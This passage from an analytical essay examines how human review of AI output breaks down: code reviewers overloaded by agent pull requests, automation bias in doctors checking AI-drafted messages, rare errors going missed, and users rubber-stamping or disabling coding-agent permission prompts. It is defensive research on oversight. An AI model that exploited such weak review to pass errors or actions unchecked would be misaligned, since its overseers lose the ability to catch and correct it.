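Many companies have tried to solve the problem by having AI do some of the reviewing. In Chen and Stratton's November data, 79.1% of companies had adopted AI review tools, though people still did most of the reviewing.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of a large multinational software company where developers have wide access to AI. Three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and then collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. In the survey, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier.

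Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review, or often saw its comments, had no less difficulty keeping up. Those who used AI for review at all reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not, with a correlation of 0.16. The researchers suspect that people turn to AI for review because they have so many pull requests. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day.

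In the same survey, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Reviews could be faster without bringing relief if there were more of them. If AI cut the time per review by a quarter while the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, as it did at Chen and Stratton's companies, the total work would rise by 2% (0.75 × 1.357 = 1.02). The survey can't show how developers would have coped without AI, because only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review. Only about 9% of those invited responded, and people who were struggling may have been keener to answer.

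The interviews suggest why reviews have become harder as well as more numerous. Reviewers used to check trusted colleagues' work only lightly. Now they often can't tell how closely the author has read the AI's code, so an experienced colleague's pull request may need as much scrutiny as a beginner's. In the survey, 49% said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said it had become less common. Pull requests that were too large had become more common according to 60%, and less common according to 13%.

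An author who submits code without understanding it saves time, but the reviewer then has to work out what the code is for. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and Roy, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, uses the term "reviewability debt" for the missing groundwork: the reasons for a change, evidence that it works, and a person who takes responsibility for it. AI review tools can find faults in the code, but they cannot easily supply a reason that the author never had.

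### Whether reviewers read more closely or wave changes through

Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer and drew more comments. Other studies describe reviewers who skip changes or approve them without comment. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents said they now more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted in reviews, and 19% said they did so less often.

Faros AI, a company that sells analytics for engineering teams, analyzed two years of data from 22,000 developers in *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026). Treude and Baltes report its findings that the median time in review rose by 441.5% and that pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the program without any review rose by 31.3%. Faros AI also reports 54% more bugs per developer and 242.7% more production incidents per pull request.

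Faros agrees with Chen and Stratton that review has become slower, but they disagree sharply about bugs. Faros compared each organisation's period of lowest AI adoption with its period of highest adoption. Adoption has mostly risen over time, so this largely compares earlier months with later ones, and the result includes everything else that changed in between. Chen and Stratton compared adopters with companies that had not yet adopted, which removes the changes common to all of them. But they averaged over companies that may have used agents only lightly, while Faros looked at the heaviest use. Both could be right if the harm appears only when use is heavy.

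Faros has a commercial reason to report a problem that its products help measure. Jellyfish sells similar products, but its agreement with Chen and Stratton let it check their manuscript only for confidential information.

A study of one company shows how code review can become slower and less thorough at the same time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

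He and colleagues report that people reviewed a falling share of pull requests. Multiplying the shares by the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of how the number of pull requests reviewed by people changed.

| Pull requests | Share before | Share after | Approximate change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 3.1 times |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
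| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11% | 32% | 9 times |

The company's staff therefore commented on more pull requests than before, while about nine times as many went through without any human review. Review would appear to be intensifying if measured by total effort, but collapsing if measured by coverage. Chen and Stratton's estimate of review labour measures effort and Faros's 31.3% measures coverage, which may explain some of their disagreement.

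Automatic approval can widen the difference. If a company lets simple changes through without human review, the reviewers are left with the hard ones. The average human review then becomes longer and draws more comments, even if each reviewer works as before.

The share of changes the company had to revert (undo) did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the revert rate does not measure outages or code that will be hard to maintain. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

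The studies may also have observed companies at different stages. John Wang (2026), chief technology officer of the software company Assembled, reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that its median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after it adopted coding agents. Assembled then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes. The company that He and colleagues studied also began approving some changes automatically late in the study period. If this sequence is common, review first slows down, and companies then reduce the share of changes that people review. A study that averages over the months soon after adoption would mostly capture the longer waits.

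Incentives also work against careful review. At He and colleagues' company, the target counted merged pull requests and did not reward careful review. Newman and colleagues' interviewees described pressure from code authors as well as managers. One said that people "want an approval, they don't want a review".

### Agent changes in public projects

Reviewers in public software projects treat AI-written changes differently from human-written ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people within the same projects. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, a slightly higher share than for human ones. But AI agents were the only reviewers for 57.63% of those reviewed, so a person took part in the recorded review of only about 30% of all the agents' pull requests.

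So whether an agent's change counts as unreviewed depends on whether an AI review counts as a review. The question matters in companies too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review the code those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

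Projects can also refuse to merge a change that nobody has approved. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes for slow code in five public repositories, where almost all the agent changes came from one product, Devin. Maintainers merged 95% of the agent changes and 96% of the human changes that someone other than the author had approved. Without such approval, 12% of agent changes and 61% of human changes were merged, and the humans had usually merged their own. In one project, a person's deletion of some code was merged, while the same deletion from a bot's account stalled awaiting approval.

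A developer who uses an agent at work often submits its code under their own name. A project with strict rules for bot accounts may then apply only its ordinary rules to the AI-written change. Public projects that label agents clearly are therefore a poor guide to how often AI-written code goes unreviewed inside companies.

Even the best records miss some reviews. A maintainer may read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. Treude and Baltes point out that developers increasingly check code inside their conversation with the agent, before or instead of opening a pull request. Faros's figure for unreviewed merges could then keep rising even if someone had read every change. Some projects have turned off pull requests, so they disappear from later samples. If AI contributions had burdened these projects most, the remaining ones will make the problem look smaller than it is.

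Records of approvals and comments don't show how carefully anyone read the code. A reviewer may think for an hour before approving a change without comment, or may post a long comment that an AI tool drafted. To measure how carefully reviewers read, researchers would have to give them changes with known faults and count how many they find. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment to count the defects reviewers find in agent-written changes.

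### Products without tests or expert colleagues

AI-written code has an advantage over many other AI products because automated tests reject a good deal of broken code before a reviewer sees it. Newman and colleagues' interviewees noted that some errors still pass the tests. One described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have damaged the way nearly everyone viewed their email, and the team noticed only after the change had gone in. There may be no test for AI-written legal advice or summaries of medical records, so only a reader can catch the errors.

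Software companies can also turn some of their programmers into reviewers, because AI saves programmers time and they have the skills to check its work. This is how the companies in Chen and Stratton's study could increase review labour by 43.4% while cutting coding labour. A patent office has no freed-up staff to reassign, because AI saves time for the applicants and creates work for the examiners.

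A pull request can wait overnight, so a shortage of reviewers first appears as a delay, which managers notice and can measure. Customers won't wait that long for a chatbot's answer, so a company with too few reviewers is more likely to send answers unchecked. Bad answers are also harder to undo than bad code, because a software team can often revert a change within minutes, while a company can't withdraw advice that a customer has already followed.

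The finding that bug reports stayed flat is especially hard to apply outside software. Users generally notice when a program crashes, but someone who receives a wrong but plausible answer about a pension may never find out, so complaints could stay steady even if errors increased.

In other respects, software is harder to review than most AI output. Pull requests can run to hundreds of lines, and a good reviewer needs to know the surrounding code. A trainer for Facebook's assistant M could judge a message about a restaurant booking in seconds, and a company can teach that job much faster than an engineer can learn a large program. For products with short, simple outputs, enough reviewers are probably easier to find than the delays in code review suggest. The delays are a better guide to products whose outputs take an expert a long time to check, and the companies that make those products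 often lack both the tests and the spare experts that software companies have.

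## Why reviewers miss more errors when there is more to check and less to find

The worked examples so far have assumed that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong answers they see. Real reviewers tend to catch a smaller share when they have less time for each item and when errors are rarer. Both can happen as a product grows and improves.

Reviewers who check every answer miss V × p × (1 − d) wrong ones, where V is the number of answers, p is the error rate, and d is the share of wrong answers that reviewers detect. If a product's use grows tenfold while its error rate falls from 4% to 1% and the detection rate falls from 80% to 50%, reviewers miss 6.25 times as many wrong answers as before.

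| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a day (V) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate (p) | 4% | 1% |
| Wrong answers a day | 400 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 50% |
| Errors caught | 320 | 500 |
| Errors missed | 80 | 500 |
| Missed errors per 1,000 answers | 8 | 5 |

The model has become four times as reliable, yet more than six times as many errors reach users. Use has grown faster than reliability, which multiplies the missed errors by 2.5, and weaker checking multiplies them by 2.5 again. To keep missed errors at 80 a day, reviewers would have had to catch 92% of all errors.

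Each answer is still safer than before, since 5 in 1,000 are wrong after review instead of 8. Naito argues that where errors can do severe harm, the absolute number of failures should decide how much error is tolerable. That makes sense for a regulator or insurer, who has to deal with all of the harm, but someone deciding whether to trust a single answer should care more about the rate.

The company would have trouble noticing that its reviewers now catch a smaller share of errors. They used to reject 3.2% of answers and now reject 0.5%, which looks like pure improvement. A manager who still believed in the 80% detection rate would infer from the 500 caught errors that 125 had slipped through, when the true number is 500. Review also starts to look wasteful because, at three minutes a check, each caught error now takes 10 hours to find, up from 1.6.

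The fall from 80% to 50% is an assumption, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the idea behind it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators of industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch a system that usually works and to step in when it fails in unfamiliar ways. People are bad at watching for rare events, and without the routine work they lose the practice they need to step in.

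### Less time for each check

When reviewers have more work than they can handle, they may hurry. The best evidence on how hurrying affects review comes from the US patent office, which sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application and reduces it by about 10–15% with each promotion. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, a junior examiner got 45.1 hours per application and a senior one got 23.4.

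Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications that the office finished with between 2002 and 2012. As the time examiners had for review fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. Owners renewed the resulting patents less often, and later patents cited them less.

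Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same examiner earlier in their career, so that the results wouldn't just reflect senior examiners being more lenient people. Promotions did not come at fixed points in a career, which let them separate the effect of having less time per application from the effect of experience. Supervisors generally assigned applications at random within a field. Some of the higher promotions also freed examiners from having a colleague sign off their work, but others cut the time without changing that. The weak point is that a higher grant rate isn't the same as a higher error rate, so Frakes and Wasserman have to assume that examiners with enough time mostly decide correctly.

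An examiner who cannot state a reason for refusal has to grant the patent, so rushing is much more likely to cause wrong approvals than wrong refusals. Many review processes for AI products have the same bias, because a reviewer can approve an answer with one click but has to find the fault, and often write a replacement, to reject it.

The obvious remedy is to give reviewers more time. According to Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, researchers estimated that doubling patent examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in legal and application costs alone. The patent office would have to keep paying for the extra hours to keep the savings, and few companies can calculate the cost of their missed errors so precisely.

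Office workers who use AI can overload their reviewers, as programmers do. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe experts who need hours to check a 50-page report that a colleague produced in 15 to 30 minutes, and who sometimes have to "let it go". These accounts come from an industry panel and conversations with organisations, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it.

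### Errors that rarely turn up

Reviewers with plenty of time still miss things they seldom see. In the example above, a reviewer who checks 20 answers an hour encounters an error about every 75 minutes when the error rate is 4%, and about every five hours when it is 1%.

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for targets. They missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared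 less than 0.15% of the time.

People who expect to find nothing may stop searching sooner, need stronger evidence before calling something a target, or look in the wrong places. Some misses come from habit, because a person who has pressed "nothing here" hundreds of times presses it again too fast.

How well people know what they are looking for also matters. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, observers searched for both specific targets and anything belonging to a broader category. When the category targets were the rare ones, observers missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific ones. A person reviewing AI output usually has the harder task, because they are looking for anything wrong with the answer, which is a very broad category.

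Something similar seems to happen with text, though the size of the effect may differ because reading an argument isn't the same as searching a picture. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Peer reviewers had passed all of these papers, although anyone can check a reference in a minute. The estimate doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other invented references the reviewers caught.

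Researchers have tried many remedies for the rare-target effect, with poor results. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that the effect persisted when researchers showed people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, filmed them while they searched, split the image in two, or made them wait before answering. Rewards help somewhat, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that how often a target appeared influenced people more than how much it was worth.

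Planted targets work better. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. In one version, they mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T, into the 250 real ones. After each extra display, they told the student where the T had been. Students found more of the real targets in this version. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the planted displays raised the share found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

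Planted targets helped mainly because they made people expect targets more often, and because people looked sooner at shapes that resembled the ones they had been finding. The feedback mattered less. This also limits the method, since people got no better at finding one kind of target when Becker and colleagues planted only the other.

A company could copy this cheaply. If 1% of its answers are wrong, adding about four planted errors to every 100 real answers would raise the error rate that reviewers see to about 5%. But a company can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. A new model may fail in new ways, and reviewers would then be watching for the old model's mistakes.

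It is unclear whether the gain lasts, because each experiment covered only a few hundred displays. Many countries require airports to project fake weapons into images of real luggage, but they have mainly used the results to train and monitor screeners. Inserting extra targets may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that when Wolfe's group inserted bursts of frequent targets, people found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase.

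A second reader is the other common remedy. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the relevant formula. If M₁ and M₂ are the events that the first and second check miss an error, the chance that both miss it is

P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁).

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how many of the errors missed by the first reviewer the second one catches. In the example above, the first reviewer misses 500 errors a day. If the second catches half of those, 250 remain. If the missed errors are mostly subtle and the second reviewer catches only a fifth of them, 400 remain, even though the company has nearly doubled its review work.

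According to Becker and colleagues, experiments have had mixed results on whether using two searchers reduces the tendency to miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images was no more sensitive than having two people screen each scan. A company with few reviewers should probably try planting errors in the answers before paying to have every answer read twice.

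### Doctors who sent the AI's mistakes

People in the search experiments had to find the target unaided, but a reviewer of AI output starts from a finished, usually well-written answer. This invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots also showed this bias, with error rates of around 55% even though they had the information they needed to notice the mistake.

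In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to messages from fictitious patients, and four of the drafts contained a planted error. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and one gave outdated advice on vaccination. A third understated the urgency of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug, when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

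Biro and Ratwani report in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and that only one doctor caught all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error and that 35–45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. So at least a fifth of the doctors edited a faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital that took edits as proof of careful reading would have counted these edits as successful reviews. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe.

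In this test, 22% of the drafts contained an error, so errors were not even rare. But the doctors knew that no real patient was waiting, which may have made them less careful. The reported results also don't include doctors who wrote their own replies, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made without AI.

Reports from working hospitals describe much less deference to AI. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 professionals in a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts an AI wrote for them between October 2023 and August 2024. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live trials needed to edit nearly all the AI drafts before sending them.

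But clinicians used few drafts partly because the drafts were weak. In New York, use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital improved its instructions to the model. As drafts improve, clinicians will send more of them, and the simulated test, in which most drafts were good, will become the more relevant guide. The live figures also don't show how many errors clinicians missed in the drafts they used.

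Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, because the reviewer has to remember the conversation or work out what a full note would contain. Only five of the 20 doctors in the message study noticed that the reply about the sick child didn't mention ketoacidosis. Omissions were also the most common error in a second study by Biro and Ratwani's group, in which two AI note-takers listened to 11 scripted consultations, each performed by two pairs of people. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, most often leaving out something the patient or doctor had said.

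Biro and Ratwani suggest that software could highlight critical passages such as the names of medicines. This may well help reviewers catch misspelled names, but software can't highlight a missing sentence, and the highlights could draw attention away from the rest of the text.

A more demanding remedy is to ask people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar measures, known as cognitive forcing, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI only gave explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. The result is more valuable because, as Naito notes, explanations have often failed to reduce automation bias. But these were short experiments, and a busy reviewer who dislikes a procedure will look for ways around it. Reaching an independent answer can also take as long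 as doing the whole task, in which case the product saves hardly any labour.

### Better tools and less effort

Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people check less when the AI is better. 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Some worked without AI, some with a tool that was right about 75% of the time, and some with one that was right about 85% of the time. Recruiters with the better tool spent less time on each application and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker one. The better tool's advantage was fairly small, so a modest drop in the recruiters' effort was enough to cancel it. A much larger advantage would be harder to cancel this way.

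Checking less when errors are rarer is often sensible. A three-minute check may be worth doing if it finds an error one time in 25, but may not be if it finds one only one time in 1,000. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, and several said that how much they checked depended on what was at stake. One described examining an AI's work at first and later deciding, "I can offload this."

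Reviewers check too little when skipping a check saves them three minutes and any error they miss harms someone else, such as a customer or patient. They also have to estimate the error rate from the errors they notice, so a reviewer who misses half the errors will think the model makes half as many as it does and will check even less.

Permission requests from coding agents are an extreme case because dozens can arrive in an hour and nearly all are harmless. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described approving commands without examining them. One said users know the result they want and don't care which commands the agent runs to produce it. Other users turn the requests off, and experienced users of Anthropic's agent do this about twice as often as newcomers.

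If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 98, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. As with code review, only a test with planted faults can show whether users approve requests out of fatigue or justified trust.

### Confident and wrong

In their main study, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a defect but passed the checks. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

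The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there are results, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they had rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for fixed ones, so a company that lets reviewers pass any answer they feel sure of would be relying on a very weak indicator of whether errors remain.

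People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent much longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of the difference must be time spent on the repair.

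Activity on the screen could mislead a manager. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. While not typing, they were probably reading and thinking. Software that measured engagement by keystrokes would have rated participants as less engaged on the tasks where they fixed the defect.

Noticing one failure made people alert, but apparently not for long. When a silent defect came right after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the gap holds up in larger studies, planted errors have to recur often to keep people alert, which fits the results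 with planted targets.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort and looks promising. A company can do this only if it later finds out which answers were wrong.

Programmers who knew the language better also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Apparently, people catch errors by knowing the subject, and experience with the tool does not replace that knowledge.

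All of this took place in one sitting, and two-thirds of the tasks had defects. Real coding agents fail much less often on simple jobs, so silent defects would be rarer and, judging by the search experiments, harder to catch. But professional programmers with a stake in the product might be more careful.

### Losing the skill to check

If reviewers catch errors by knowing the subject, review depends on how they keep that knowledge. Bainbridge's operators had learned by running the plant by hand, and automation took that practice away. The World Economic Forum's article gives the modern example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and gradually gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out.

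*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to point out growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. It compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

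That is a large drop for such a short time, especially among experienced doctors, which is a reason for caution. The centres did not randomly assign patients to the AI, so those examined without it after its introduction may have differed from the earlier patients. The doctors may also have become less attentive because they were used to the AI's help, and that effect could pass within days of removing it. Three months seems short for a well-practised skill to decay. Either way, the doctors found less when they worked alone, and reviewers are needed for the cases the AI gets wrong.

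One possible remedy is for reviewers to regularly do some of the work without AI, as pilots have to practise flying without the autopilot. The World Economic Forum's article recommends this for office workers. It takes time, and reviewers don't get the AI's help on those cases. A company can also hire reviewers who still do the job elsewhere, but there will be fewer such people as their other employers adopt AI.

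### When the model is better than its reviewer

A reviewer who misses half the errors still removes the other half, so weak review might seem better than none. This is true only if reviewers leave correct answers alone. Let f be the share of correct answers that reviewers wrongly change. Review then improves accuracy only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f.

With an error rate of 4% and a detection rate of 80%, reviewers fix more answers than they spoil as long as they wrongly change less than 3.3% of the correct ones. With an error rate of 1% and a detection rate of 50%, that limit falls to about 0.5%. If reviewers check 100,000 such answers a day and wrongly change 1% of the correct ones, they fix 500 answers and spoil 990, which leaves the company with 490 more wrong answers a day than it would have without reviewers.

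Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

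This is probably because people have to judge whether to trust the AI or themselves, and they are better at this when they know more than it does. Human-AI combinations also tended to gain on tasks that involved creating something, but did worse on tasks that required choosing between options, as reviewers do when they approve or reject an answer.

Most of these experiments gave people an AI's advice on their own decisions, which is a little different from having them review a finished product, and all of them date from before mid-2023. Models have since passed human experts on many more tasks, so the unfavourable case has become more common. The World Economic Forum's article cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which experts score about 65% and the leading model of 2026 about 94%. On those scores, the questions that only the model gets right must outnumber those that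 only the expert gets right by nearly six to one, so an expert who overruled the model at every disagreement would introduce far more errors than they corrected.

Reviewers can do better than that, because reading a good argument for an answer is easier than finding the answer. Errors also differ in importance, so a reviewer who makes ten trivial answers wrong but catches one dangerous error may still be worth having. And a reviewer may have information the model was not given, such as what a customer said on the phone that morning. A nurse who has just seen a patient can correct a model that has far more medical knowledge, but only on points that depend on having seen the patient.

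## Gaps that more data or engineering can close

A performance gap is closable if, for any target error rate above zero, a finite amount of extra data, model improvement or engineering would bring the gap's error rate below that target. This definition ignores cost, so a closable gap can stay open for years because paying people to correct the errors is cheaper than closing it.

If a scheduling assistant misreads dates written in the European order, enough examples or one well-written rule will fix the problem. But if a user who knows two Davids asks for a meeting with David and gives no hint which one, the assistant will sometimes choose the wrong one, no matter how many meetings it has booked.

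### Corrections per use

A simple formula separates the two kinds of gap. Let n be the number of times people have used the product so far. The corrections needed per use are then

a·n^(−β) + c.

Here, *a* sets how many closable corrections a new product needs, *β* (beta) sets how quickly they fall as use accumulates, and *c* is the rate of corrections that remains because of inherent gaps. Closable corrections per use halve each time cumulative use quadruples if *β* is 0.5, or each time it grows about tenfold if *β* is 0.3.

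The formula is only an illustration, but it resembles curves that researchers have measured. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the same data. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. Most theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35, so the models improved much more slowly than expected.

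For a translation model of fixed size, error followed a power law plus a constant, the same form as the formula above. The constant came from the model's limited capacity, and a larger model could lower it. So a company can't conclude that it has reached the inherent floor just because its correction rate has stopped falling.

Hestness and colleagues measured errors per training example, not corrections per use. A correction can be more useful than an ordinary example because it comes from a case the model got wrong, but it can also be useless if nobody uses it. Even so, practitioners have reported similar rates. After talking to dozens of machine learning teams, Casado and Bornstein wrote in *Taming the Tail* (2020) that developers may at some point need ten times the data for a twofold improvement, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.30.

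Hestness and colleagues also found that better model designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, which in the formula means a smaller a and the same β. Such designs can still help a great deal, because at the exponent of 0.128 measured for translation, halving the error through data alone would take about 225 times as much data.

Later work has supported this general pattern. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) concluded that language tasks need the most data because their accuracy improves most slowly as data is added. That conclusion applied to models trained for one task. Companies now usually start from a general model already trained on an enormous amount of text, so a new product may need far fewer corrections from its first day. The product's own data still brings diminishing returns.

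### What growth does to the total

A company has to staff for the total number of corrections, which is the rate per use multiplied by the volume of use (V). If use grows by a steady percentage each year, cumulative use grows in proportion to current use. The total number of closable corrections then grows as V^(1−β). At a β of 0.5, a tenfold increase in use still roughly triples these corrections.

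The table shows this for several exponents. The last column uses the earlier example of an institution that starts with twice the reviewer time it needs and hires nobody while use grows by 30% a year. It is calculated as if all review work consisted of closable corrections.

| β | Closable corrections after use grows tenfold | Years until overload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no learning) | 10 times | 2.6 |
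| 0.07 (slowest measured) | 8.5 times | 2.8 |
| 0.13 (translation) | 7.4 times | 3.0 |
| 0.35 (fastest measured) | 4.5 times | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 5.3 |
| 1 | unchanged | never |

At the measured exponents, learning from use alone delays the shortage by a few months to a year and a half. The total can fall while use keeps growing only if β exceeds 1 or the model improves for other reasons. With 30% growth and a β of 0.3, closable corrections rise by 20% a year. Better models would cancel that rise if they cut errors by 17% a year, which is a modest rate by recent standards.

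The outlook is also better for a product that has stopped growing. Its data keeps accumulating while its volume stays flat, so the total number of closable corrections falls. If β is 0.3, a product used at a constant volume has half as many closable corrections after ten years as after one. A sudden jump in use raises the total, because the new users arrive before their data can improve the product.

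Corrections from the floor grow in proportion to use. Suppose the product in the earlier example needs corrections to 5% of its 10,000 daily answers, with 4 percentage points due to closable gaps and 1 to inherent gaps, and that β is 0.5. Suppose also, generously, that it refers exactly the answers that need correcting, and that a reviewer spends 3 minutes on each.

| Answers a day | Closable corrections | Floor corrections | Corrections per 100 answers | Reviewers needed |
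|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 1,265 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 1.4 | 117 |
| 10,000,000 | 12,649 | 100,000 | 1.1 | 939 |

The cost of review per answer falls by more than three-quarters, which would satisfy a company that charges by use. But the company needs far more reviewers, and the share of their corrections that improve the product in a way that reduces later work falls from four in five at first to just over one in ten by the last row.

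A company would get little warning from a pilot. If it had seen only the first two rows and extended the trend, it would expect to need about 390 reviewers at ten million answers, less than half the true number. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) describes the same effect in models that recover images from noisy measurements. The exponent looks smaller when researchers plot the total error than when they first subtract the error that would remain with unlimited data. Once the error that more data can remove is small compared with that remainder, more examples no longer help.

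One customer's corrections often don't help the next, although the argument so far assumes they do. Casado and Bornstein mention a music streaming company that needed a separate playlist model for every country it served, and analytics firms that often built a new model for each factory assembly line. If growth comes entirely from such customers, each one starts at the top of the curve, and the corrections that more data or engineering could eliminate grow in proportion to use, just as the floor does.

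### Requests of a kind nobody has seen

Corrections that more data or engineering could make unnecessary persist partly because people keep asking for new things. The Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next request will be of a kind the product has never received, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of requests so far.

Suppose a support assistant has handled 1,000 requests, which its makers sort into 140 kinds.

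| How often the kind has appeared | Kinds | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Many times | 20 | 800 |
| A few times | 60 | 140 |
| Exactly once | 60 | 60 |

The chance that the next request is of a kind not yet in the log is about 6%. Exactly 60 of the 1,000 logged requests are the only one of their kind, so if one request were removed at random, the chance that its kind would then be missing from the log would be 60 in 1,000. The next request is in much the same position as the removed one.

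Suppose that after 10,000 requests, 300 kinds have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next request is of a new kind has halved from 6% to 3%. But if the assistant now handles 1,000 requests a day instead of 100, its staff see about 30 unfamiliar requests a day instead of 6.

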